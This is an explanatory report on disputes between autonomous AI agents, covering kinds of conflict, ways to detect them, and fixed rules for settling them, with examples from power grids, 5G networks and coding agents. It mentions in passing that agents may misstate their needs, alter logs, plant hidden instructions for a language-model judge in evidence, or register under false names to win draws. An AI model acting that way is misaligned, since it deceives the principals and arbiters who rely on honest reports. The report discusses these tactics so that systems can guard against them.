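# Dispute resolution between autonomous AI agents: automated adjudication and human arbitration

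## Disputes between AI agents and the ways to settle them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal without a person approving each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets the model use tools such as a payment account or a code repository. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents are in dispute when their demands cannot both be met, or when they rely on conflicting accounts of the facts, and somebody or something has to decide.

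AI agents can come into conflict even when each is working as designed. For example, one program on a local power grid may manage costs while another keeps reserves for an outage. If the grid's battery is half full on an evening when electricity is expensive, the cost program will try to discharge it so that the utility buys less power, and the reserve program will try to charge it. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of such a pair. For the same hour, the cost program called for discharging the grid's batteries at 337.5 kilowatts, and the reserve program called for charging them at the same rate.

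Suppose a retailer's buying agent orders 10,000 translated product descriptions from a translation firm's selling agent for $2,000, due at noon on Friday. The seller's record gives the delivery time as 11:52, but the buyer's gives it as 12:07. The buyer's agent has also rejected 800 descriptions because they still state sizes in inches. Each company stands to gain from its own version.

The battery dispute can arise wherever one organisation runs several agents. The retailer's dispute requires agents with different owners to deal directly with each other, which is only beginning to happen in 2026. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Inside a company,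 agents that serve different employees encounter each other through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Between companies, the closest working example to the translation order has an agent on only one side. Pactum's software negotiates for Walmart within set limits, and people respond for the suppliers.

Payment firms are preparing for transactions with AI agents on both sides. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). The AI company Anthropic had already run a small market of this kind, described in its *Project Deal* (2026), where 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without human sign-off. But the participants were colleagues, each spending $100 of the company's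 money, so they had little reason to cheat.

### Four kinds of dispute

A dispute over a scarce resource arises when two agents need it and there isn't enough for both, such as when both need the same hour on a shared computing cluster. If the hour is worth $40 to one agent's principal and $25 to the other's, a price of $30 settles the dispute because only the first principal would pay it.

A dispute over which objective prevails can look similar but is harder to settle. The cost program and the reserve program need the battery to run in opposite directions, and a compromise halfway between charging and discharging at full power would leave it idle. Settling the dispute requires knowing how much money the utility would give up for another hour of reserve. The utility could make the two programs bid for control of the battery, but it would first have to give each a budget, and the budgets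 would largely decide which one won. The result would reflect the utility's own ranking of its goals or, if it never ranked them, however the budgets happened to be set.

Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, also judge that prices work well when many agents with private valuations compete for resources, but poorly "where the dispute is over ends, not resources". Their paper is an individual draft with no official standing, posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. They distinguish demands that contradict each other from demands that are only in tension. If one instruction caps a mobile cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second and another requires more than 8, no setting satisfies both, and somebody has to refuse one or rank them. A minimum bandwidth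 and a maximum cost may or may not be compatible, which leaves room for bargaining.

A dispute over facts, such as whether the file arrived at 11:52 or at 12:07, has a right answer even if nobody can find it. If the retailer would pay $300 for a favourable ruling and the translation firm $500, those bids show what the ruling is worth to each company, not when the file arrived. A timestamp from a server that neither company controls would help. Janz and colleagues leave disagreements about the state of a network to the software that synchronises its records, because they consider such disagreements important only when they push agents toward conflicting actions. That is reasonable for a network, where an agent can often measure again, but nobody can re-measure the time of last Friday's delivery, and $2,000 depends on it.

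A dispute over performance is about whether what happened fulfils the contract, and it can arise even when both sides agree on all the facts. For example, the upload may have begun at 11:52 and finished at 12:07. Both records are then true, but the companies disagree about whether "due at noon" refers to the start or the end. Reid and colleagues describe how this can happen in handoffs between organisations, when a data field labelled "deadline" means different things to the two sides and each agent acts on its own reading without noticing the difference. The 800 descriptions in inches raise the same problem, since the retailer may think translation includes converting units while the translation firm does not.

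*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft of a protocol for commercial disputes, starts from the point that a tamper-evident record can prove which steps an agent took but not that those steps satisfied the contract. Better logging would therefore not remove disputes over whether the contract was satisfied. The remedy is to define what the contract requires before the work starts, if possible through acceptance criteria, which are tests that decide whether a delivery meets the contract.

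Technical schemes for coordinating agents do not always cover every kind of dispute. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that serve different principals and work on the same files or plans. Its eight standard categories of conflict include contention for resources, contradictory goals and contradictory assumptions. None covers a broken contract, although implementers may add their own categories.

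### One owner or several

If the cost program and the reserve program deadlock, the utility can overrule either of them. Qian and colleagues observe that a single principal can always do this as a last resort, but that among several independent principals "no such fallback exists". For example, the retailer cannot order the translation firm's agent to issue a refund. The two companies can agree on a settlement, follow a policy they both accepted earlier, or go to an arbiter they both accept.

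The line is less sharp than this suggests, because ownership is only a rough guide to whether somebody has authority over both sides and can act in time. In the MPAC paper's leading example, the coding agents of two engineers, Alice and Bob, both set out to edit the same login files, one to patch a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. Neither engineer commands the other's agent, but they are on the same team, and teams ordinarily have a manager. Separate companies also have courts above them, but courts are far too slow for most of what agents do.

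Conflicts between agents can also go unresolved when a single organisation owns them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for agents, lists conflict among one organisation's own agents as an unsettled question. An owner can overrule its agents only when it notices a conflict, and it may never have decided how much money a given amount of reserve is worth.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that both sides share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may join under a common agreement such as a marketplace's terms, or agents may meet strangers' agents on the open internet with no governing body. A common agreement lets companies set a dispute procedure in advance, and Reid and colleagues list such a clause among the available safeguards. The clause is meant to provide one authoritative interpretation, so that a settlement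 does not stall when each principal insists that its own agent acted correctly.

The parties to a dispute are the agents' principals, whatever the agents do. Stone's draft follows American agency law on this point, so an agent may flag a problem, but the principal decides whether to file a dispute.

### Who proposes and who imposes

The common names for ways of settling a dispute differ in who puts forward the outcome and who can make it stick.

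| Procedure | Who proposes the outcome | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Nobody; each party must accept |
| Mediation | The parties, or a mediator who suggests terms | Nobody; each party must accept |
| Arbitration | The parties argue their cases and the arbitrator draws up a ruling | The arbitrator, because the parties agreed to be bound |
| Adjudication | Whoever has the authority to decide | The same decision-maker, on the strength of an agreement, ownership or law |

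Adjudication is the broadest of these terms, and arbitration is one form of it. The definitions come from human practice. Under the United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, a mediator is a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO)'s *Guide to Arbitration* describes mediation as a continuation of the parties' own negotiations with a neutral person's help. Arbitration requires consent at the start, according to WIPO's *What is Arbitration?*, but the arbitrators' decision then binds both sides. Online dispute systems often use these procedures in sequence. The model process of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law goes from negotiation to mediation and then, if necessary, to arbitration.

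The definitions depend on power, so they also apply to software, whatever its makers call it. In one version of the battery simulation, a fixed formula averages the two programs' proposals each round. The formula acts as a mediator during these rounds, but if the proposals have not converged after ten, it acts as an adjudicator, because its last average takes effect.

### From fixed rule to human ruling

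Adjudication ranges from fully automated to fully human, though people often present it as a choice between the two. At one end, a program applies a fixed rule, such as "the earlier request wins", the same way every time. Next is the AI judge, a language model that reads the claims and evidence and issues a ruling. In a demonstration by Qian and colleagues, a model acting as arbiter resolved a conflict that the agents had failed to settle. Further along, an AI drafts the ruling and a human approves or changes it. At the far end, a human hears the case and decides alone.

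Fixed rules and AI judges both count as automated adjudication, since their decisions take effect without a human ruling. Escalation means passing a case from either of them to a human arbiter, who has authority to decide it. One system can combine several of these methods. Stone's draft has a single pool of arbitrators that may contain both people and models, while the MPAC protocol allows automated settlement but also lets a dispute be escalated to a human at any stage.

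An AI can in practice decide a dispute even when a human signs the ruling. For example, a reviewer who approves 300 AI-drafted rulings an hour has only twelve seconds for each.

The difference matters in law. In UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), experts who met in Hong Kong in December 2025 reported doubts about whether purely automated "decisions" are enforceable under the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. They want dispute platforms to disclose how control is divided between humans and automated tools. These doubts matter less where software can also release the money. If a third party holds the $2,000 in escrow until the transaction or dispute is settled, and pays it out based on an automated ruling, the winner doesn't need a court, though the loser may.

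### Criteria for comparing the methods

Seven criteria matter when comparing methods: correctness, efficiency, fairness, resistance to manipulation, speed, cost, and the ability to explain and reverse a ruling. Not all of them apply to every dispute. A ruling is correct if it matches the facts and the contract, so correctness is the main test for the late delivery. The dispute over an hour on the computing cluster has no correct answer, so the better test is efficiency, which is how much of the possible value the outcome delivers. Giving the hour to the principal who values it at $25 instead of the one who values it at $40 wastes $15.

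Fairness covers both the procedure and the result. The experts' submission to UNCITRAL calls for procedures that treat parties equally, give each a full opportunity to present its case, and include measures against bias, including bias in algorithms. Results are harder to assess, and the parties' satisfaction is a poor measure of them. In trial versions of its employee market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model as their agent without their knowledge. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is even-handed. People who do not notice a bad deal will not complain about it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is fair.

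A settlement method's resistance to manipulation matters most when the agents act for different principals, because a principal may gain from a false report. An agent can overstate its need for a resource or submit an altered log. If the judge is a language model, the agent can also hide instructions to that model in the evidence.

How fast and cheap a method must be depends on what is at stake and what happens while the parties wait for a ruling. Under the MPAC protocol, the contested files freeze if no ruling arrives within a time limit, so a slow arbiter stops everyone's work on those files. The mean price in Anthropic's market was about $20, and an hour of a professional arbitrator's time would cost many times that. The experts' submission proposes quick, simple procedures for small claims, with a way to opt out when a case is valuable or complex.

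An explanation lets the losing side check a ruling, and the same submission proposes that platforms make all the material behind an outcome traceable. Whether an outcome can be reversed depends on what has already happened. The utility can recharge its battery the next morning, at some expense. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a binding commitment or sent data to another organisation, its owner cannot undo that alone. To reverse a payment it has already made, the retailer needs the translation firm's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

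## Detecting conflicts between agents

Agents are in conflict when no joint action satisfies every agent's demand. A joint action is a full list of what each agent does and when. Let F be the set of joint actions that the system can carry out, and let Dᵢ be the set that would satisfy agent i. A group of n agents is in conflict if

F ∩ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ = ∅

which means that no feasible joint action belongs to every agent's set.

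Two agents can control the same thing without being in conflict. The cost program and the reserve program clash because a battery cannot charge and discharge at once. But if the cost program accepted any discharge rate above 100 kilowatts and the reserve program accepted any rate below 150, a rate of 120 would satisfy both. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes a similar test for programs that adjust a mobile network whenever a measurement leaves its acceptable range. Two such programs can share a setting if their acceptable ranges overlap.

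### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose three agents each request 40 units of a resource with a capacity of 100. Any two requests total 80 units, which fits, but all three total 120. A program that compares agents two at a time will approve every pair and miss the conflict.

A program can detect a conflict over a single shared capacity by adding up all the requests and comparing the total with the capacity. Detection is harder when the demands are of different kinds, because the smallest group of agents in conflict can be any size. Twenty agents form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. A program can test all the demands at once, but this shows only whether there is a conflict, not which agents would have to give way.

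Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, produced almost exactly this conflict on a working 5G testbed. O-RAN is a design for mobile networks in which control applications from different vendors run side by side. One application divided a cell's capacity into three slices reserved for different services, initially 34%, 33% and 33%. Another guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the whole cell's capacity. In a 17-minute run, the detector logged 49 episodes in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 147 in which a single guarantee exceeded its slice's share.

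Those counts are weak evidence of how common such conflicts are, because the researchers created the conflicts on purpose. No slice could receive more than 39%, so a guarantee of 40% was always impossible. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the totals depended largely on how long the run lasted.

Some definitions of conflict cover only pairs. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) defines three kinds, in which two applications set the same parameter, set different parameters that affect the same performance measure, or set different parameters, one of which shifts the other. These definitions help an operator identify which applications could interfere with each other, but they do not add up the applications' requests.

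The formal definition covers incompatible demands but leaves out contradictory facts. Two records that put the same delivery at 11:52 and 12:07 contradict each other regardless of what anyone wants. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) distinguishes cases where one agent holds both contradictory items from those where different agents hold one each. The translation order is the second kind, so nobody can notice the contradiction until someone compares the two companies' records.

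### Five types of conflict

Janz and colleagues sort conflicts between network-management agents into five types. Their draft is an individual submission with no official standing, and it expires on 12 December 2026 unless they renew it.

| Type | Example | Where it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One instruction caps a cell's data rate below 5 megabits per second and another requires more than 8 | On inspection |
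| Soft contradiction | One demand sets a minimum bandwidth and another a maximum cost | In operation |
| Action and ordering conflict | Two agents change the same device, and the result depends on which goes first | On inspection |
| Impact-level conflict | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature undoes the gain | In operation |
| Intent against non-intent constraint | An agent's plan runs into a setting that an engineer applied by hand | On inspection |

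Order matters when, for example, one agent restarts a router while another is moving traffic off it, because customers stay connected only if the traffic moves first. The last type of conflict is between an intent, which is a goal that an owner has delegated to an agent, and a setting made by hand. No agent represents the manual setting in a negotiation, so the draft suggests either restating the setting as an intent or applying a rule of precedence.

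The last column of the table, which divides conflicts into inspectable and emergent, comes from Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, the slides that accompany the draft. They consider this division more important than the five types when choosing a method. A conflict is inspectable if somebody can find it by reading the agents' instructions and plans. It is emergent if it appears only when the system tries to meet all the demands together. Under the formal definition, a checker can determine whether the sets overlap only if it has their contents. It can compare 5 megabits with 8, but it may be unable to predict how an antenna's new angle will affect coverage three streets away.

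According to the draft, most conflicts in live operation are emergent, though it gives no counts. If this is right, a system that only checks plans will be weakest at detecting the most common kind of conflict.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector checks declared plans before any agent acts. In Sinha and colleagues' testbed, each application writes its command to a shared log, with the time, the target and the value requested. The detector collects the commands from one interval and tests them against fixed conditions, such as whether the guarantees total more than 100%. These tests need only arithmetic, but somebody has to know the right conditions in advance.

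*Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) describes a detector that learns which settings affect which measurements. It estimates these links from network data, draws them as a graph, and searches the graph for patterns that indicate conflict. If the estimate omits a link, the search can miss a conflict.

Rehearsal requires a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system that operators keep in sync with the real one. The software loads the current state into the twin, applies all the proposed actions together, and runs the simulation forward. It compares the predicted results with the limits and rejects or ranks the actions before anything happens in the live network. Because the actions run together, a good twin would reveal the conflict between the three requests for 40 units even if nobody had written a rule about their sum.

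A digital twin is useful only while it resembles the real system. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated a dispute over a cell's transmit power, in which an energy-saving application proposed less power and a coverage application proposed more. Their software used a twin to choose a blend of the two proposals, then compared the twin's prediction with what the network did. When the average error grew too large, the software stopped using the twin and returned to the best setting it had already tried on the live network.

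The researchers then made the twin drift by 10 decibels, a tenfold error in power. A method that kept relying on the twin fell 11.19 points short of the best achievable result on their scale of combined throughput and energy use. With the fallback, the shortfall was 0.55 points. The fallback assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same, so it would help less in a network that was changing quickly.

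The last kind of detector assesses the impact after the agents have acted. It records the network's settings and performance beforehand, then checks whether any of the same measurements cross a limit afterwards. If one does, the detector restores the last configuration that worked or alerts an operator. Finding the cause is difficult. If call quality drops after two agents act within the same minute, the cause could be either agent, both together, or something external, such as a crowd leaving a stadium. Undoing one change at a time can separate these causes, but customers have poor service in the meantime. Wadud and colleagues also point out that such a detector cannot prevent the original conflicting action.

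Janz and colleagues recommend using all of these in layers. Fixed limits first exclude actions that no agent may take. A decision method, such as a priority rule or a market, then chooses among the remaining proposals. The twin tests the candidates, and monitoring with rollback deals with the twin's errors. Each layer makes up for a weakness in another. Without limits, the twin has too many possibilities to explore, and monitoring alone lets every conflict do some damage before anyone reacts.

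### A conflict of timing

The draft's worked example is a conflict that checking each request separately would not reveal. An operator is enlarging a slice that carries low-latency traffic, and four automated functions take part. One directs the change. A transport function recalculates routes and the weights that decide which data waits in a queue, which takes seconds to minutes to settle. A radio function adjusts each slice's share of radio capacity within a fraction of a second. An admission function lets in new sessions up to the slice's quota.

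The radio function finishes early, taking capacity from a neighbouring slice, and the admission function is letting in sessions under the new, larger quota. Until the new queue weights take effect, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target and its users at the edge get too little throughput. If the radio function takes half a second and the transport function takes 40 seconds, these problems could last for most of those 40 seconds.

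Each function is doing its job correctly, and the final configuration may satisfy all of them, in which case a checker that looks only at the end state will find no conflict. A joint action therefore has to include when each agent acts, and the limits have to hold at every moment during the change. Delaying the radio change and the new sessions until the queue weights take effect might avoid the harm, but the upgrade would happen later.

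Janz and colleagues propose setting delay and capacity limits for each slice and choosing one plan that covers both the enlargement and the admissions. The operator would test that plan on a digital twin and keep a working configuration to fall back on. The twin would have to simulate the transition, with each function running at its own speed, because a simulation of only the finished network would show no problem. The example is hypothetical, and the draft reports no trial of the remedy.

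### Misses, false alarms and delay

Some of the clearest measurements come from coding agents, because Git, the standard tool for combining code changes, can test directly whether two edits clash. *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports a conflict rate of 27.67% in simulated merges of agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase.

Checking whether two agents edited the same file can miss conflicts. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, tested this check on 715 pairs of pull requests. Git found 167 conflicts, and in 79 of them (47.3%) the agents had edited no file in common. This can happen because the file lists show only what each agent changed since its own starting point, while Git compares both versions with their last common ancestor. One agent's version may include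 edits that other people made after that ancestor to files the second agent changed.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to rank pairs by risk from each version's history. They then ran Git's test on the pairs it ranked riskiest among 497 that were not in its training data.

| Share of pairs tested | Conflicts missed | Tested pairs with no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.5% | 24.0% |
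| 20% | 41.9% | 32.0% |
| 33.3% | 18.8% | 42.8% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 54.6% |

A false alarm does little harm here, since it only leads to an unnecessary test. The test takes a median of 0.02 seconds, so Subramanian and colleagues advise running it on every pair. A hundred open pull requests form 4,950 pairs, which would take under two minutes at that speed. Ranking pairs would be worthwhile for slower checks, such as building the program and running its tests.

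Git compares only text, so slower checks are necessary. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes textual conflicts from build conflicts, where the combined code does not compile, and semantic conflicts, where it compiles but behaves wrongly. A semantic conflict can occur, for example, when one agent changes a function to return centimetres while another writes code that still expects inches.

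*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) came closer to measuring these deeper conflicts. Two agents each wrote half of a small program without seeing the other's half. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which are incompatible formats. A detector compared the structure of the two halves before they were combined. Of 204 combined programs, 124 failed at least half of their tests, and the detector had missed 46 of these. Of its 104 warnings, 26 were false alarms.

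The results varied with how detailed the agents' instructions were. With the least detailed instructions, only one warning in 30 was false. But 43 of the 51 programs failed in that condition, so a detector that flagged every program would have been right 84% of the time. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes.

Finding a conflict did not help to repair it. When another agent combined the two halves, the result passed 52.7% of tests with or without the detector's report. When that agent had the full instructions but no report, the result passed 88.9%. Knowing that one half uses lists and the other dictionaries helps little if the agent does not know which format the program needs.

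Experiments with a newer model also suggest that agents need more than a warning. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports success rates for pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents on two sets of tasks. The rates were 16% and 57% when the agents were unaware of each other, 20% and 63% when they could exchange messages, and 56% and 83% when they had an idealised form of communication.

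Preventing conflicts by holding work back causes delay. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 codebases under different scheduling rules. Allowing only one pull request at a time removed every overlap between files but lengthened total completion time by a median of 167.3%. Delaying only the work a model predicted would overlap removed a median of 91.7% of overlaps and added 65.0% to the time. The replay assumed agents do not react to being delayed, and many of the overlaps would have been harmless.

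Evidence from mobile networks is weaker. Wadud and colleagues found no shared dataset of labelled conflicts for comparing detectors, and they question some of the reported results. One system for screening service requests has a reported accuracy of 93%, but it uses simple rules to compare the requests in pairs and a language model only to explain the outcome. In another study of control messages arriving out of order, most of the detectors' scores were within 0.001 of what a program would get by always answering "yes". That can happen when nearly all the test cases are positive.

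Reducing false alarms can also increase misses. In *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection*, Barbosa, Borba and colleagues (2025) added a more precise analysis to tools that look for semantic conflicts in human developers' code. False alarms fell significantly, but the tools missed so many more conflicts that the researchers called the increase prohibitive. Which error is worse depends on its consequences. A false alarm that delays a routine code change by a minute matters less than a missed conflict that cuts off emergency calls.

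### When agents hide or misstate their plans

A check of declared plans is reliable only if the declarations are accurate. If each of the three agents needs 30 of the 100 units but declares 40 to be safe, the checker reports a conflict at 120 units, although they need only 90 in total. If each agent instead declares 30 and takes 40, the checker approves the plans and the system runs out of capacity.

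The system can handle understatement by holding each agent to what it declared, but only if the limits work. In Sinha and colleagues' testbed, slices exceeded their configured maximum in 13% of measurements during one period and 39% during another, because the equipment treated the maximum as a weighting rather than a ceiling. Overstatement is harder to handle because an agent that reserves too much stays within its limit. It has a reason to ask for less only if reserving capacity costs it something, as in some auctions.

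Agents can have an incentive to misreport. Wadud and colleagues cite research in which a network function gained by misreporting its preferences, yet none of the systems they surveyed makes truthful reporting the best strategy. Janz and colleagues recommend recording the source and reliability of each report. But they also cite work on service markets in which monitoring did not discourage cheating among agents that deal with each other repeatedly, while binding commitments and competition between providers removed the incentive to cheat.

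Another approach is to predict conflicts from agents' behavior. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on logs of two network applications that had each run alone, then searched for conditions, such as particular movements of phone users, under which the two would clash if they ran together. The researchers checked the 20 highest-ranked warnings in a simulator. The warnings were correct 91.0% of the time when both applications issued commands for the same connections, and 78.0% of the time for a hidden conflict, in which each application stayed within a power budget alone but the two together exceeded it. Random search achieved 11.5% and 7.5%.

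These figures measure how many warnings were correct and exclude the conflicts the method missed. The method also assumes that an agent will keep behaving as it did in its logs, which a deceptive agent may not do. Finally, it needs logs from both sides. A company can demand them from a supplier whose software runs on the company's network, but the retailer cannot demand them from the translation firm.

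Even honest agents' descriptions of their work are an imperfect guide to whether they will change the same files. Subramanian and colleagues asked a language model to predict this from the opening descriptions of two pull requests. It ranked an overlapping pair above a non-overlapping one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no file in common, so a check for shared files may miss two agents doing the same job.

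Agents that serve competing companies also have legitimate reasons to keep their plans private. A buying agent's full plan, for example, may show how much its principal would pay. Such agents could declare only the time slot, file or amount they want, without giving their reasons. This would be enough to detect three requests for 40 units when there aren't enough to fill them all, but not a conflict caused by undeclared side effects.

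## Settling conflicts by fixed rules

When a detector finds that three agents have each requested 40 of the same 100 units, at least one must get less than it requested. The quickest way to decide which one is to apply a rule that the owner chose before the conflict arose. A program can do this almost instantly, and a losing agent can check the outcome by applying the rule again.

First-come order grants requests as they arrive until the capacity runs out. Fixed priority ranks the agents once and always serves the highest-ranked first. With random tickets, a program draws a new number for each agent every time and serves the agents with the lowest numbers. Rotation also ranks the agents, but shifts the ranking by one place each round. The last rule rejects all the requests if they conflict.

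Suppose agents A, B and C each request 40 units in each of three rounds, and each round has room for only two requests. A has the fastest connection and the highest initial rank, and C has the slowest connection and the lowest initial rank.

| Rule | Rounds won by A, B and C | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| First-come order | 3, 3, 0 | Speed |
| Fixed priority | 3, 3, 0 | The ranking |
| Random tickets | 2 each on average | Luck |
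| Rotation | 2, 2, 2 | Whose turn it is |
| Rejection of all contenders | 0, 0, 0 | Nobody wins |

Tickets give the agents equal odds, but C still has a 1 in 27 chance of missing all three rounds. Rotation prevents this as long as the same agents compete every round. But if C needs capacity only every third round and ranks last in each of those rounds, it never gets any.

None of these rules depends on what the capacity is worth, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating its need. But the rules waste value when they give the capacity to the principal who values it less. The hour on the computing cluster is worth $40 to one principal and $25 to the other, so a ticket draw would waste $7.50 on average.

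Agents can manipulate the rules in other ways. If three agents enter a draw for a single prize, one of them can raise its chance from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 by registering under a second name. Under rejection, an agent can block a rival by asking for whatever the rival wants. Fixed priority is hard to manipulate once the ranking exists, but companies that share a system would first have to agree on the ranking.

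### The costs of first-come order

First-come order favours whoever has the better connection. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated drone traffic over a city where two service providers file flight plans through one shared server. A sudden airspace restriction forces 40 flights to replan almost at once. Each provider checks a plan against the flights already accepted, and has to start again if another flight is accepted during the check. Priority therefore goes to the flight whose check finishes first, even if another flight asked earlier.

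One of the first provider's flights was never accepted under normal conditions. Its chance of acceptance rose as Jessen slowed the second provider's connection. When the 40 flights were filed within 30 seconds, the slowest of the repeated checks took nearly 30 seconds, while a drone already in the air had only 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted.

First-come order also needs a way to stop two agents from claiming the same thing at the same time. This is usually a lock, which lets only one agent at a time use a file or record. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which coding agents pick tasks from a shared list, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task.

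Such a lock only needs to last a moment, but agents that hold locks while they reason can cancel the benefit of working in parallel. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early design at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Some agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three. Cursor eventually had planning agents create the tasks, and worker agents no longer coordinated with each other.

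*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locking on ten workloads where agents competed for shared data. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks (agents waiting for each other indefinitely) per trial and ran only 1.04 times as fast as having the agents work one after another. The main alternative lets agents work freely but makes an agent start over if its data changed in the meantime. It ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence and used 1.83 times as much model text.

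Their own system used a form of fixed priority to run 1.4 times as fast as agents working in sequence, with nearly the same correctness. It sets an order among the agents at the start, lets them all work at once, and notifies an agent when another's change may affect something it has read. The agent then repairs only the affected steps. This depends on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials a low-cost model misjudged whether a notice mattered.

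Deadlock can occur even when a clear rule decides who gets each resource. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) placed five agents around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork first, everyone waits. The simulator gave any contested fork to the lowest-numbered agent, but the share of runs that ended in deadlock or ran out of time still ranged from 25% with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose moves at random failed in 13.3% of runs.

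The researchers then told Gemini agents in even-numbered seats to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left fork first. None of the 20 runs failed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may find such a rule unprompted, but adding a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort.

### Five rules on the same tasks

*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares all five rules on a grid where agents move one cell at a time and cannot share a cell. Its version of first-come order carries out the moves one by one, while the other four rules collect every agent's proposed move and settle them together.

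The first test used eight situations with six agents each. The researchers ran every situation in all 720 possible orders of the agents under all five rules, for 28,800 trials. With ranks and tickets held constant, the four joint rules produced the same final positions in every order. First-come order produced four different results when agents competed for a cell, and six when they followed each other in a line.

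The second test used 2,160 episodes to measure whether agents reached their goals within 24 time steps. In one task, six agents had to pass through a doorway. In another, four agents each had to visit the same central cell and return home.

| Rule | Doorway: agents that finished | Doorway: agents with eight or more failed moves in a row | Central cell: agents that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come order | 89.58% | 4.17% | 100% |
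| Fixed priority | 91.67% | 7.64% | 100% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% | 100% |
| Rotation | 88.89% | 8.33% | 100% |
| Rejection of all contenders | 31.25% | 68.75% | 0% |

Rejection prevents collisions and makes the order of arrival irrelevant, but it can leave all the contenders stuck. The agents followed scripts that took the shortest path, so rejected agents tended to propose the same moves again. The study does not establish whether a language model would step aside after a few refusals. In 30 recorded runs with language models, the 5,379 proposals that the researchers could check never included two valid moves to the same cell, so the choice of rule made no difference.

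The other four rules performed about equally well. In the doorway, fixed priority and rotation differed by only four agents out of 144. Fixed priority may also look better here than it would elsewhere, because agents stop competing once they reach their goals, which gives lower-ranked agents a turn. In the example with three requests for 40 units, A and B come back every round, so C never gets anything. Chen and colleagues say their results do not show long-run fairness for any rule.

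The rules also don't always allow as much movement as possible. Suppose two agents want the same free cell, and a third wants the cell the second now occupies. If the first agent wins, only one agent moves, but if the second wins, two do. Across 120 random situations, the best choices would have allowed 495 moves. Tickets allowed 488, fixed priority and rotation 487 each, rejection 465 and first-come order 451.

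The study also exposed a bug in an older version of the software, which did not add up the requests. In all 72 cases where four agents asked to use an object with too few places, that version admitted too many of them.

### Who draws the tickets

A system that uses random tickets should draw them with ordinary code. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older model, for random numbers from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. At that rate, two copies that each chose a ticket would both choose 42 about 61% of the time. When asked to flip a coin, the model answered heads 85% of the time.

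Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice when they should choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play games without communicating. In games that reward both players for choosing different actions, several smaller models got close to the worst possible score. Two leading commercial models did much better across all the games. With a fixed rule based on a ticket or index number, agents don't need to guess what the other will choose.

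Giving the agents a tool that generates random numbers only partly solves the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that strong models can draw numbers reasonably well this way, but that code often sets a fixed starting value and so returns the same "random" number every time. When the agents have different owners, each owner also has reason to distrust a draw that the other side controls. Chen and colleagues' software draws the tickets before it checks the order of arrival and stores them in its log, so anyone with the log can see who should have won.

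### A language model instead of a tie-break

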